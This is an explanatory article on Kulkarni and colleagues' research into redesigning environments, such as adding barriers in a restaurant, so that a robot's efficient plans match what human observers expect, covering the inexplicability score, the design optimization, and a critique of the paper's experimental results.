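# Anagha Kulkarni on designing environments for interpretable robot behavior

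## Why a robot's best plan can surprise people

Environment design means changing the place where a robot or other agent acts so that it behaves in some desired way. Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, applied it to robots that work among people. These people often have a mistaken idea of what the robot can do, so behavior that is efficient for the robot looks odd to them.

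Their running example is a restaurant where a robot carries orders from the kitchen to two booths. Customers expect it to take the short route between two tables. The robot cannot pass there, so it goes around, which looks like a pointless detour to anyone who doesn't know the gap is impassable. The robot cannot fix this by changing its own behavior, but the owner could put up two barriers that visibly close the gap. Customers would then expect the longer route, and the robot would keep driving as before.

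The proposal is that when a robot repeats the same tasks in a structured place such as a warehouse, factory or restaurant, changing the surroundings once can be better than having the robot act less efficiently on every run to match what people expect, or leaving them puzzled. Whether two barriers are worth adding depends partly on how often the robot makes the trip.

### Two models of one robot

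Kulkarni and colleagues work in classical planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions from an explicit description of a task. This description, called a planning problem, lists the available actions and the facts that can be true or false, such as "the robot is in the kitchen" or "the tray is loaded". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. For example, to move from the kitchen to the next square of floor, the robot must be in the kitchen and the way must be open. Afterwards, "the robot is in the kitchen" is false and "the robot is in the next square" is true. The problem also includes a starting state, a goal and a cost for each action. The goal usually fixes only a few facts, such as "the food is at the booth". A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the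 start to the goal. Its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

Explicable planning uses two planning problems. The robot model describes the robot's actual task, while the human mental model describes what an observer believes the task to be and may get the robot's actions, starting state or goal wrong. In the restaurant, the customers think the robot can move between the tables, but it can't. The barriers remove that route from the customers' model and leave the robot's model unchanged.

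The mental model is the robot's model of itself as the human sees it. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015), which introduced explicability, described it as "one level deeper" than the models in earlier planners, which covered what the human could do and wanted. Nobody can observe the mental model directly. Kulkarni and colleagues assume it is available, reasoning that developers of any deployed product already work with some generic picture of their users and can learn one from earlier interactions.

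That is a strong assumption. In *Explicability?*, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019), all five of whom also co-wrote the 2020 paper, had pointed out that people vary widely in how they expect a robot to carry out a task, and that a model learned from a crowd may be of little use with one individual. A restaurant, for example, has new observers every evening. The assumption is safest for simple routes across a floor, where, as Chakraborti and colleagues also noted, it is reasonable to suppose that people expect the shorter path. It is much less safe for a robot that stacks blocks or loads trucks.

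### The inexplicability score

A robot's plan is explicable to the degree that it is close to what the observer expects. Kulkarni and colleagues measure the shortfall, which they call the inexplicability score:

$$\mathcal{IE}(\pi_R) = \min_{\pi_H \in \Pi_H} \delta(\pi_R, \pi_H)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the robot's plan, $\Pi_H$ is the set of plans the observer expects, and $\delta$ is a measure of the distance between two plans. The formula takes a minimum because an observer may accept any of several plans, so only the distance to the nearest one matters. The most explicable plan is the one with the lowest score among those the robot can carry out. If several tie, the robot chooses the one with the lowest cost.

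The definition leaves the distance open. For their computations the authors assume that the observer expects the plans that are optimal in the mental model, and they compare plans by cost alone:

$$\delta(\pi_R, \pi_H) = \begin{cases} e^{\,|c_H(\pi_R) - c_H(\pi_H)|} & \text{if } \pi_R \text{ reaches the goal in the mental model} \\ \infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term $c_H$ is the cost of a plan as the observer estimates it. Every action costs 1 in both models, so cost is just the number of steps. All the expected plans have the same length, so the robot's plan differs in cost from each of them by the same amount, and taking the minimum has no effect. The score is therefore the exponential of the number of extra steps. A plan with no extra steps scores 1, one with two scores 7.39, and one with four scores 54.6. Each extra step multiplies the score by about 2.72, so the penalty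 for a four-step detour is more than seven times that for a two-step one. Kulkarni and colleagues offer no measurements of real observers to support such a steep curve, and it is best read as a modeling choice that penalizes long detours heavily.

A plan's distance is infinite if the observer thinks the robot cannot carry it out. If customers believed that the robot could not open doors, any plan in which it opened one would score infinity, however sensible the plan was. The robot can therefore never do well by being faster than expected, because the expected plans are already the shortest that the observer considers possible, and anything shorter must involve a step the observer thinks impossible. A real customer might be pleased by such a plan, and would at least learn something about the robot, but it gets the worst possible score under this distance, and the authors treat it as invalid.

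Perfect agreement scores 1 on this scale, not 0. This does not affect comparisons between plans, because subtracting 1 from every score would leave their order unchanged, but it does affect percentages. A change that removes a two-step detour entirely lowers the score from 7.39 to 1, a fall of only 86 percent, even though no surprise remains.

The distance also ignores where the robot goes. Suppose there are two equally short ways to a booth and every customer expects the robot to take the left one. A robot that takes the right one still scores 1, because by assumption the observer considers all shortest plans equally likely. Similarly, a robot that steers around a puddle and one that rolls back a square and then forward again each take two extra steps, so both score 7.39, even though most people would find the second much stranger.

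In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a textbook on this line of research, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2022) caution that cost difference works only if the designer knows the observer's costs exactly and the observer cares about nothing else. They list other distances that compare what the plans contain. Action distance is 1 minus the share of actions that two plans have in common. If each plan has five distinct actions and they share three, there are seven distinct actions in all and the distance is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. This measure ignores the order of the actions. Other distances compare the successive states that the two plans pass through, or the links by which one action sets up the next. A designer can also collect people's ratings of plans and fit a formula that predicts the ratings from these distances. The cost-based distance is easy to compute, which matters when a program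 has to recompute the score for every possible rearrangement of a room.

### Explicable, legible and predictable behavior

Researchers use several related terms for robot behavior that people can understand. Chakraborti and colleagues tried to organize these terms using pictures of a grid with a robot that cannot move backwards.

In their scheme, explicable behavior is what an observer who knows the goal would expect. Legible behavior helps an observer who does not know the goal infer it. If the robot might be heading for any of three places, a legible plan begins with moves that make sense for only one of them. Predictable behavior helps an observer who knows the goal anticipate the rest of the plan, because the robot's first moves leave few ways to finish.

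A robot's behavior can be explicable without being predictable, or the reverse. When several routes to the goal are equally short, all of them are explicable, but if the robot's first move fits two of them, the observer can't yet predict which one it will take. In one of the pictures, the robot has an arm sticking out that might hit a wall, so a longer route suits it better. After the first step of that route, only one continuation remains, so the observer can predict every remaining move but still finds the whole route strange.

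Researchers do not all use these terms this way. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) call a robot's motion predictable if it matches what an observer expects for a known goal, which is nearly what Kulkarni means by explicable. They score predictability by how probable each step of the motion is, on average, under a model of human expectations. They use "legibility" in its usual sense and measure it as the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal, averaged over the motion with more weight on the early part. They add that exaggerating a motion can make the goal clearer but the motion itself less expected. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) defines both terms the same way. Zhang and colleagues had earlier called a plan predictable if people can guess the robot's next subtask, and said this was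 the counterpart of what researchers on robot motion called legibility. Kulkarni and colleagues design only for explicability, so their barriers are not meant to show which booth the robot is heading for.

### Acting as expected, or explaining

Before researchers considered redesigning the environment, a robot whose observer had a wrong mental model could either act as the observer expected (explicable behavior) or correct the observer's model (explanation). Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, call these dual functions because both aim to have the observer understand the robot correctly.

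To act as expected, the robot searches for a plan it can carry out that is close to the expected ones, and accepts some loss of efficiency. If it could crawl through the gap between the tables, for example, it could please the customers by doing so, but service would be slower on every trip. In the restaurant Kulkarni and colleagues describe, the robot cannot get through the gap even slowly. Sreedharan and colleagues draw the general lesson that the robot can use the mental model to guide its choice of plan but cannot always follow it, because the expected plans may be extremely inefficient or impossible for the robot to perform.

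Explanation changes the observer's mental model and leaves the robot's plan as it is. Planning researchers call the main version model reconciliation. The program compares the robot's model with the observer's, finds the differences that make the plan look wrong, and tells the observer about them in statements such as "this action has that precondition" or "this fact does not hold at the start". For a restaurant customer, it would be enough to say that the robot cannot pass between those tables. Once the customer knows this, the detour is the best plan in the customer's model too.

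Kulkarni and colleagues point out that when the observers keep changing, the robot has to give the same explanation over and over. Some places also make talking difficult, and a message takes time and attention and can arrive too late to be useful. Everyone who walks in learns from a barrier, including people the robot never addresses, but this works only for facts that a physical object can make obvious. A closed passage is about the easiest of these to show. It would be much harder to use an object to explain that a robot is avoiding a route because its battery is low.

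### How the work developed

The paper came mostly out of Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University, where Kulkarni began her doctorate in 2015. Zhang and colleagues, including Sreedharan and Kulkarni, posted it that November and presented it at ICRA, a robotics conference, in 2017. Their example was a robot told to darken a room. If the robot has trouble moving around, for instance, its easiest plan may be to smash the light bulbs. The people nearby may not know about that trouble, and they would much prefer that it close the blinds or flip the switch.

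Zhang and colleagues did not assume that the mental model was known. They had people label each action in sample plans with the subtask it seemed to serve, trained a statistical model to predict the labels, and scored a new plan by the share of its actions that received a label. A ten-action plan with two unlabeled actions would score 0.8. They tested the method in simulation and with human subjects watching physical robots. Chakraborti and colleagues later objected that a person may well understand what each action is for without having expected the plan, so the labels arguably mix explicability with predictability.

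Kulkarni led the next step, which replaced the labels with distance from an expected plan. Kulkarni, Zha and colleagues first posted *Explicability as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* in November 2016. A three-page version, *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, appeared in 2019 at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. The researchers learned from people's ratings how to combine several plan distances into one score, used that score to steer the planner, and tried the method on a delivery robot. The 2020 paper keeps the idea of distance to the nearest expected plan but replaces the learned score with the exponential of the cost difference.

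The idea of changing the environment was first presented on 12 July 2019 at a workshop on explainable planning in Berkeley. The program published by ICAPS (2019), the planning conference that hosted the workshop, lists "Design for Interpretability" as the first paper of the first session, by Kulkarni, Sreedharan, Sarah Keren, Tathagata Chakraborti and Kambhampati. David E. Smith, formerly of NASA's Ames Research Center, joined them as an author of the full paper for the robotics conference IROS in 2020, which marks Kulkarni and Sreedharan as equal contributors. Keren, then at Harvard, had already researched environments that make an agent's goal easy to recognize, and Chakraborti had moved to IBM Research.

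Kulkarni's thesis, completed at Arizona State in 2021, covers behavior that informs observers and behavior that hides information from them. Environment redesign is a small part of it. Her poster on the thesis research, *Synthesis of Interpretable and Obfuscatory Behaviors in Human-Aware AI Systems*, presents redesign only as an option for when explicable behavior is infeasible or too expensive. Section 3.4 of the 2022 book repeats the IROS paper's restaurant example, definitions and formulas almost unchanged, but leaves out its experiments on standard planning problems.

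## How the design problem weighs surprise against cost

Kulkarni and colleagues turn the restaurant owner's decision about the barriers into an optimization problem. It starts with an environment, which consists of the robot model and the human mental model, and a list of available modifications, such as a barrier at a particular spot. Each modification has a cost, and the cost of a set is the sum of the individual costs. The designer also needs a rule that determines the two models after any set of modifications. The solution is the set, possibly empty, that leads to the best environment.

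In principle, a modification can alter almost any part of a planning problem: the facts that describe the world, the preconditions, effects and costs of actions, the starting state or the goal. It can even alter the robot, which Kulkarni and colleagues count as part of the environment. They start with one task performed once, then extend the problem to several tasks, and then to the same tasks repeated many times.

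### One task

For a single task, the designer wants to keep three quantities low:

$$\min_{\xi}\;\; \mathcal{IE}_{min}(\xi),\quad C(\xi),\quad c_R(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the chosen set of modifications and $C(\xi)$ is their cost. $\mathcal{IE}_{min}(\xi)$ is the inexplicability score of the robot's most explicable plan in the modified environment, and $c_R(\xi)$ is that plan's cost to the robot.

The third quantity, plan cost, rules out changes that make a robot easy to understand by making it less useful. Kulkarni and colleagues justify including it with the extreme case of a robot locked in a cage. Nobody is surprised by a robot that cannot move, and a cage may be cheap, so a designer who counted only surprise and the price of the modifications might well choose one. But the robot would never deliver any food, and the cost of reaching its goal would be infinite.

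Only the designer weighs surprise against plan cost. In any given environment, the robot follows its most explicable plan, whatever the plan's cost, so only the choice of environment can limit the cost of meeting expectations.

### Several tasks

A robot waiter serves more than one booth, and a barrier that makes one route look sensible may do nothing for another. The second version of the problem therefore has a list of tasks, each with a probability, and replaces the score and the plan cost with their averages:

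$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{IE}_{min}] = \sum_i p_i\,\mathcal{IE}_{min}(i)$$

The same modifications apply to every task, so the designer incurs their cost only once. The best set may help in only some of the tasks, and in the others the robot behaves as explicably as it can.

Rare tasks usually have little effect on the average. But if observers believe that every plan the robot has for some task is impossible, its score is infinite and so is the average, even if the task comes up once in a thousand runs. A designer using this formula would have to fix that task first or leave it out.

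### Repeated runs

In the third version, the robot performs $T$ runs, each on one of the tasks drawn at random. The cost of the modifications still counts only once, while plan cost counts on every run, so total plan cost is $T$ times the average. The modifications cost the same whenever the designer makes them, so they might as well be in place before the first run.

Surprise accumulates differently. Kulkarni and colleagues reason that a person is most surprised on first seeing the robot do something odd, less so the next time, and may eventually ignore it. They represent this with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The first run counts in full, the second counts $\gamma$ times as much, the third $\gamma^2$ times, and so on. The sum of these weights is

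$$S = 1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma$ gives $\gamma S = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{T}$. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first and last terms, so $(1-\gamma)S = 1-\gamma^T$ and

$$S = \frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

Total surprise is $S$ times the average score for a single run. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value in the restaurant demonstration, $S$ is 1 for one run, 6.51 for ten and 9.95 for fifty. As the number of runs $T$ grows, $\gamma^T$ shrinks toward zero and $S$ approaches, but never reaches, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 here.

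Kulkarni and her coauthors describe $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the person ignores the odd behavior. This produces the formula only if the ignoring is permanent, so that with $\gamma = 0.9$ there is a 10 percent chance after each run that the person stops noticing for good. If the person instead decided afresh on every run, the expected surprise would be the same each time, and the total would grow in proportion to $T$.

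To compare environments, the authors combine the three quantities into a weighted sum:

$$\alpha\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{IE}_{min}] \;+\; \beta\,C(\xi) \;+\; \kappa\,T\,\mathbb{E}[c_R]$$

The weight $\alpha$ applies to surprise, $\beta$ to the modifications and $\kappa$ to the robot's plans. The best design has the lowest total. As the number of runs grows, the surprise term levels off, the modification term stays fixed and the plan term keeps rising.

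Because later runs are discounted, some surprises never justify a barrier, however many times the robot makes the trip. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 1 and a barrier adds 30 to the total. Removing a one-step detour lowers the score from 2.72 to 1, a reduction of 1.72 per run before discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, these reductions can never add up to more than 17.2, which is less than the 30 the barrier adds.

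### Changes that restrict the robot

Some modifications, like the barriers in the restaurant, change only what people expect the robot to do. The robot's plan costs the same as before, so the owner pays only for the modification.

Other modifications restrict the robot. In a truck-loading problem that Kulkarni and colleagues also study, people think that packages can go on or off a truck wherever the driver is. The designer can add a rule that loading and unloading happen only after the driver gets out. People who know the rule expect a longer procedure, so the actual one surprises them less. But the robot must follow the rule too, which may add a step it would otherwise have skipped.

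Over enough runs, the added steps outweigh the reduction in surprise. Suppose a rule lowers the score from 2.72 to 1 but makes the robot's plan one step longer, with $\alpha = 1$, $\kappa = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The rule reduces total surprise by at most 17.2 and adds 0.25 in plan cost on every run, so over 69 or more runs it does more harm than good, even if introducing it had no cost. Kulkarni and colleagues found the same pattern in the truck problem, where the best design over 50 runs was to change nothing.

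A modification could also lower plan cost, which was part of the original case for redesign. Suppose the robot can squeeze between the tables, but so slowly that the trip costs as much as ten ordinary moves, while going around costs five. It squeezes through every time because observers expect it to. With barriers in place, observers would expect it to go around, which would save five moves on every trip. Unlike the reduction in surprise, this saving does not shrink with repetition, so on a busy route it could eventually justify almost any one-time design cost.

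The paper's computations cannot show such a saving. Every action costs 1 in both models, and the robot's plan must be one that it can carry out and that people think it can carry out, so its most explicable plan is the shortest one that meets both conditions. Every modification tried in the paper removes options from one or both models, which cannot make the shortest plan any shorter. In these examples, redesign can therefore only raise the robot's costs or leave them unchanged, and its benefit comes entirely from reduced surprise.

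### The restaurant in numbers

For their demonstration, Kulkarni and colleagues put the restaurant on a grid. The robot can pick up food, put it down and move between neighboring squares. It cannot enter the two squares occupied by tables, but the customers think it can. The owner can put a barrier at any of the six passages into or between these squares, which gives $2^6 = 64$ possible designs. The weights are $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 30$ and $\kappa = 0.25$, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

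Kulkarni and colleagues ran three cases. In the first, the robot serves a new customer once at one booth. In the second, it serves a new customer once at either of two booths with equal probability. In the third, it serves the same customer up to ten times, again at either booth. The program chose no barriers in the first two cases and two in the third.

The paper's text gives the positions of the tables but not of the kitchen, so the following layout is an illustration and not a reconstruction. It puts the kitchen and booths where the tables get in the way:

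| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | Kitchen | Floor | Floor |
| Row 1 | Table | Table | Floor |
| Row 0 | Booth 2 | Booth 1 | Floor |

Customers at booth 1 expect the robot to arrive in three moves, but it has to go around the tables and takes five. At booth 2 they expect two moves and it takes six. The detours of two and four extra moves score 7.39 and 54.6, which average 31.0.

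A barrier between booth 2 and the table above it closes the straight route to that booth. The customers then expect a four-move trip through the other table's square, so the detour to booth 2 shrinks to two steps. Booth 1 is unaffected, and the average falls to 7.39. A second barrier, between booth 1 and its table, leaves only the route around, and both trips score 1. The second barrier alone would achieve nothing, because customers would still see an equally short way to each booth through the first table's square. In this formulation, the costs of the barriers add up, but the benefit of using both is not the sum of their separate benefits.

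If each barrier has a price of 1, it adds 30 to the total. Leaving out the robot's plan cost, which is the same in every case, the totals are:

| Barriers | Average score | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 6 | T = 7 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | **31.0** | 58.9 | 145.2 | 161.7 | 201.9 |
| Best single barrier | 7.39 | 37.4 | **44.0** | **64.6** | 68.5 | 78.1 |
| Best two barriers | 1 | 61.0 | 61.9 | 64.7 | **65.2** | **66.5** |

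The best design has no barriers for a single run, one barrier for two to six runs, and two barriers for seven or more. This matches the paper's reported choices for one run and for ten, and adds a middle range in which the owner should block only the more misleading route.

Kulkarni and colleagues say their single-run cases have no barriers because installing them costs more than the surprise the robot causes, and they point to $\beta$ being larger than $\alpha$. But the result depends on the scores as well as the weights. In the illustration, a robot that served only booth 2 would cause surprise of 54.6 on its first trip. One barrier would lower the total to 37.4, so it would be worth installing for that trip alone. With both booths in use, one barrier is worth installing for the first run alone if booth 2 receives more than about 64 percent of the orders.

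The result also depends heavily on the exponential in the score. Sreedharan and colleagues repeat the demonstration in their textbook, with the same weights and outcome, but they give the distance as the plain difference in cost. The two barriers make sense only with the exponential. Under the plain difference, the illustration's average detour of three steps comes to 3 × 6.51, or about 19.5, over ten runs, which is less than the cost of one barrier. Even if every trip had the four-step detour, the total would be only 26. This suggests that the textbook's description is a simplification.

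### Do people get used to a robot this way?

Some evidence suggests that surprise fades. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), people watched a robot put clothes in the wrong baskets and usually reacted more strongly to its first error than to its last. Biologists call the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus habituation. According to *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways*, the response typically falls exponentially, as it would with a constant $\gamma$. Much of the evidence for this pattern comes from simple responses in animals, including nematodes, so the curve is plausible for restaurant customers, but the value of $\gamma$ remains unknown.

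The value of $\gamma$ can determine whether a barrier is worth installing. In the illustration, the second barrier lowers the average score by 6.39 per run, so it can offset its cost of 30 only if $6.39/(1-\gamma)$ is more than 30, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.79. If customers got used to the robot fast enough to put $\gamma$ below that, the owner should never install the second barrier, however long the robot stayed in service. The authors chose 0.9 without measuring anyone's reactions.

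A constant $\gamma$ also leaves out several features of habituation listed in *Optimal information gain at the onset of habituation to repeated stimuli*. In that account, responses fall to a steady level that need not be zero, recover at least partly after a long enough break, and fall faster when the stimulus is weak. If surprise settled above zero, total surprise would keep growing with every run, and long horizons would favor barriers more than the formula suggests. A customer who came in once a month might be surprised every time. A four-step detour might take longer to get used to than a two-step one, though the formula applies the same $\gamma$ to both.

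People may also change what they expect, which is different from caring less. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) reports that 43 percent of people who returned to a coffee-making robot reacted when it worked properly after they had seen it make an error on an earlier visit. One said "oh it worked this time". Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that expectations can evolve, but their formula keeps the expected plans fixed and only reduces the weight of the mismatch. In their model, a regular who had learned that the robot goes around the tables would still expect it to go between them.

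*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) handles repetition differently. Its robot tracks how much its supervisor trusts it. A supervisor who trusts the robot more is less likely to watch it, or to stop it when it does something unexpected. The robot can therefore follow expected plans or give explanations early on, then switch to lower-cost plans once it has earned enough trust. With a fixed $\gamma$, by contrast, the penalty for odd behavior fades at the same rate whatever the robot has done before. The trust model requires much more information, including the supervisor's current trust and how it affects monitoring. This information is easier to obtain from one supervisor than from a room of diners.

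New customers are a bigger problem for the restaurant example. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that robots in public places meet both unfamiliar and returning users. In the paper's third case, $T$ counts visits by the same customer, while the single-run cases count the full cost of the barriers against one serving of one new customer. A real owner buys the barriers once for all customers. Each newcomer sees the robot for the first time, so their surprise should add up without a discount. In the illustration, five new customers served once each would produce a total of 155 with no barrier, 66.9 with one and 65 with two. Two barriers are then best after five servings, compared with seven for a single regular customer. A restaurant with many first-time visitors has more reason to install barriers than the single-run results suggest.

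### Putting unlike things on one scale

The weighted sum adds an exponential measure of surprise, the price of furniture and the number of robot moves, and its weights set the exchange rates between them. In the restaurant demonstration, one barrier counts as much as 120 robot moves. Removing the surprise of a two-step detour, the first time someone sees it, is worth about 26 moves, and removing that of a four-step detour is worth about 214. An owner might accept the first of these rates but find the last absurd, since the robot would make more than 200 extra moves to avoid briefly puzzling one customer.

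A designer could avoid fixing the weights in advance by looking at the Pareto frontier, the set of options for which no other option is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Zahedi and colleagues mention this as an alternative to a weighted sum when a robot must balance explicability against plan cost. In the illustration, the frontier consists of no barrier, the best single barrier and the best pair. The owner could compare these three directly and also consider whether the barriers get in the way of the customers and the human waiters, which the formula omits unless the designer includes it in the price.

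## How designs are found and what the experiments showed

The restaurant has only 64 possible designs, so a program can compare them all. Kulkarni and colleagues' program uses breadth-first search, starting with the unmodified room, then trying each barrier by itself, then each pair, and so on. For every design it computes the weighted total of surprise, modification cost and plan cost, and it returns the design with the lowest total.

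The modification cost is a simple sum. The other two quantities depend on the robot's most explicable plan, so the program must run a second search inside the first to find that plan for every task in every environment. For two booths and 64 designs, it searches for a plan 128 times. Each additional modification doubles the number of designs, so 20 modifications and three tasks would require more than three million inner searches.

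### Merging the two models

Standard planning software works on one planning problem at a time, but an explicable plan has to make sense in both the robot model and the mental model. Kulkarni and colleagues therefore merge the two models into a single problem that the software can solve. Planning researchers call this kind of translation a compilation.

The merged problem contains two copies of every fact, one for the robot's real situation and one for what the observer believes. Each action combines its version in the robot's model with its version in the observer's model. The planner can use an action only if each version's preconditions hold in the matching copy of the facts, and each version then updates that copy. The starting state and the goal combine in the same way. Each action counts as 1 toward a plan's length, and the planner looks for the shortest plan.

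In the illustrated restaurant layout, the customers think the robot can move from the kitchen into the first table's square, but the robot's model rules this out, so the merged problem does too. Both models allow every move on the way around the tables, so the planner returns that route. The score is the difference between the length of that route and the length of the trip the customers expect, which comes from solving their model separately.

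One copy of the facts would not be enough, because an action can have different effects in the two models. For example, after a robot with only one hand picks up a block, it can't pick up another, but an observer who thinks it can hold several blocks believes it can.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove three properties of the merged problem:

- **Soundness.** Any plan that solves the merged problem satisfies the preconditions and goals of both models, so the robot can carry it out and the observer thinks so too.
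- **Completeness.** Any plan that works in both models also satisfies every condition of the merged problem, so the planner cannot miss it.
- **Optimality.** The shortest plan for the merged problem is the most explicable one.

The third property follows from how the score treats length. Let $L$ be the length of a plan that works in both models and $L^*$ the length of the shortest plan in the mental model. The plan also works in the mental model, so $L$ is at least $L^*$ and the score is $e^{L-L^*}$. Since $L^*$ does not depend on what the robot does, the smallest $L$ gives the lowest score.

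The method assumes that at least one plan works in both models. Otherwise, the planner finds nothing and the score is infinite. It also assumes that each robot action matches one action in the mental model. The mental model can contain actions the robot lacks, such as a diagonal move, because the robot could never use them. Finally, the method assumes that every action costs 1 in both models. Equally explicable plans are then the same length, so the planner can return any of them. With other costs, the planner could still find the most explicable plan by minimizing cost as the observer sees it, but equally explicable plans might cost the robot different amounts.

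This shortcut also depends on measuring distance by cost alone. If the distance comes from people's ratings, an extra action can move a plan closer to or further from what they expect. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a car that turns left into a parking spot and only then switches on its left indicator. The last action spoils a plan that looked sensible until then. For distances like this, they describe a slower search that continues after finding its first plan and checks every other plan within a cost limit.

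The compilation simplifies one that Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues introduced in *Expectation-Aware Planning* (2019). They proved that finding a valid plan for two models is PSPACE-complete, the same complexity class as ordinary planning, which can already take exponentially longer as problems grow.

In the original version, a plan can include explanatory actions that correct the observer's beliefs. For example, a search-and-rescue robot might tell its commander that a passage is blocked before taking another route. The original can also update the observer's beliefs when the observer sees an action's actual effects. The 2020 version has neither feature, so its simulated observer learns nothing while watching.

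### Skipping irrelevant modifications

The program can reduce the number of designs by ignoring modifications unrelated to the robot's best plans or the plans the observer expects. For example, a barrier in a far corner of the restaurant would not change anyone's idea of the route to the booths.

The program has to repeat this check throughout the search. In the illustrated layout, a barrier beside the second table looks irrelevant to trips to booth 2 until another barrier closes the straight route. A program that checked relevance only at the start would miss that pair of barriers.

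For the grid problems in their tests, Kulkarni and colleagues did repeat the check. At each step of the search, the program considered only modifications that affected the plan the observer then expected. This is safe when modifications only remove options from the mental model. Removing an option that the expected plan does not use leaves that plan available and just as short. Any set of modifications that makes the observer expect a longer plan must therefore include one that interferes with the current plan, and the program can try that one first.

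### Tests on standard planning problems

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the method on three sets of problems from the International Planning Competition, a recurring contest whose problems serve as benchmarks. For each set, they used the competition's version as the robot model and wrote a mental model containing one false belief.

| Domain | What the simulated observer wrongly believed | What a modification did |
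|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | The robot can pick up several blocks at once | Required the robot to pick a block up from the table before stacking it |
| IPC-Grid | The robot can move diagonally | Ruled out particular diagonal moves |
| Driverlog | Packages can go on or off a truck wherever the driver is | Allowed loading and unloading only after the driver gets out |

The researchers generated 20 design problems per domain, each with three equally likely tasks, and tested them over one run and over ten. The weights were $\alpha = 1$ for surprise and $\beta = \kappa = 0.25$ for modifications and plan cost, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Every modification had a cost of 1, so it counted as much as a single robot action, whereas a barrier in the restaurant counted as much as 120. The planner was Fast Downward, a widely used program, with settings that guarantee a shortest plan. If a problem reached the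 30-minute limit, the design search returned the best design it had found.

These are the averages, with one total corrected for reasons given below. The scores for ten runs are discounted sums.

| Domain | Runs | Modifications | Inexplicability score | Plan cost per run | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 | 1.25 | 14.11 → 2.18 | 8.69 → 9.52 | 16.28 → 4.87 |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 1.25 | 91.90 → 14.20 | 8.69 → 9.52 | 113.63 → 38.33 |
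| IPC-Grid | 1 | 0.75 | 3,571.84 → 1,455.39 | 24.84 → 24.84 | 3,578.05 (corrected) → 1,461.79 |
| IPC-Grid | 10 | 0.75 | 23,264.19 → 9,479.32 | 24.84 → 24.84 | 23,326.29 → 9,541.61 |
| Driverlog | 1 | 0.80 | 2.26 → 1.60 | 8.46 → 9.17 | 4.37 → 4.09 |
| Driverlog | 10 | 1.20 | 14.70 → 8.93 | 8.45 → 9.71 | 35.85 → 33.50 |

For a single run, the score fell by 84.5 percent in Blocksworld, 59.3 percent in IPC-Grid and 29.1 percent in Driverlog. Plan cost rose by 9.6 percent in Blocksworld and 8.5 percent in Driverlog, where the new rules made the robot take extra steps. Plan cost did not change in IPC-Grid, because ruling out a diagonal move affects only what the observer expects.

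The drop in scores was to be expected. The program also considers making no changes, so the design it chooses can never have a higher total than the original environment. None of these modifications can shorten the robot's plan, so they can lower the total only by reducing surprise. The useful results are how much the scores fell and how much longer, if at all, the robot's plan became.

The percentages understate the improvement in Driverlog, because a robot that behaves exactly as expected still scores 1. With that minimum subtracted, the average score fell from 1.26 to 0.60, or by about 52 percent. The same adjustment gives a 91 percent reduction for Blocksworld and makes almost no difference for IPC-Grid.

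The program ran for an average of 1,800 seconds in Blocksworld and IPC-Grid, which is the full 30-minute limit. It therefore ran out of time on every problem in those two domains, and better designs may exist. In Driverlog it averaged 219 seconds, so nearly all the searches must have finished and found the best design available.

Stopping the search early favors small sets of modifications, because a breadth-first search tries those first. In IPC-Grid, the program averaged 0.75 modifications with a standard deviation of 0.44, which is possible only if it chose one modification in 15 problems and none in the other five. Some of those five may have needed two or more modifications before the score fell at all, because an observer who can no longer expect one diagonal move can often expect an equally short route using another. The program may not have reached those combinations in time.

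### An error in the results table

The published table lists the IPC-Grid total without modifications as 23,326.29 for both one run and ten. The one-run total should be 3,578.05, which is the surprise of 3,571.84 plus 6.21, a quarter of the plan cost. The ten-run total and its standard deviation appear to have been entered in the one-run row by mistake. The other totals agree with the formula, apart from small rounding differences.

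The error affects one of the paper's largest reported improvements. The table gives a 93.7 percent fall in total cost for a single run in IPC-Grid, but the corrected figure is about 59 percent, the same as for ten runs.

In the table, the ten-run scores for Blocksworld and IPC-Grid are 6.51 times the single-run scores, as the discounting formula requires. Kulkarni and colleagues make a small slip in the text, where they say the values were multiplied by the number of runs. They give this, along with the program's choice of the same designs, as the reason the percentage falls are the same for both horizons.

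### A few long detours dominate the grid results

Even with the correction, the IPC-Grid average is a poor measure of a typical problem. Without modifications, the mean score is 3,572 and the standard deviation is 12,044. With 20 problems and no negative scores, the standard deviation can be that large only if one problem contributes more than half of the domain's total.

Because the score is exponential, a single task can dominate the average. A task on which the robot takes 12 more steps than expected scores about 162,755. The domain has 60 tasks, so this one would add 2,713 to the average even if the robot behaved exactly as expected on the other 59.

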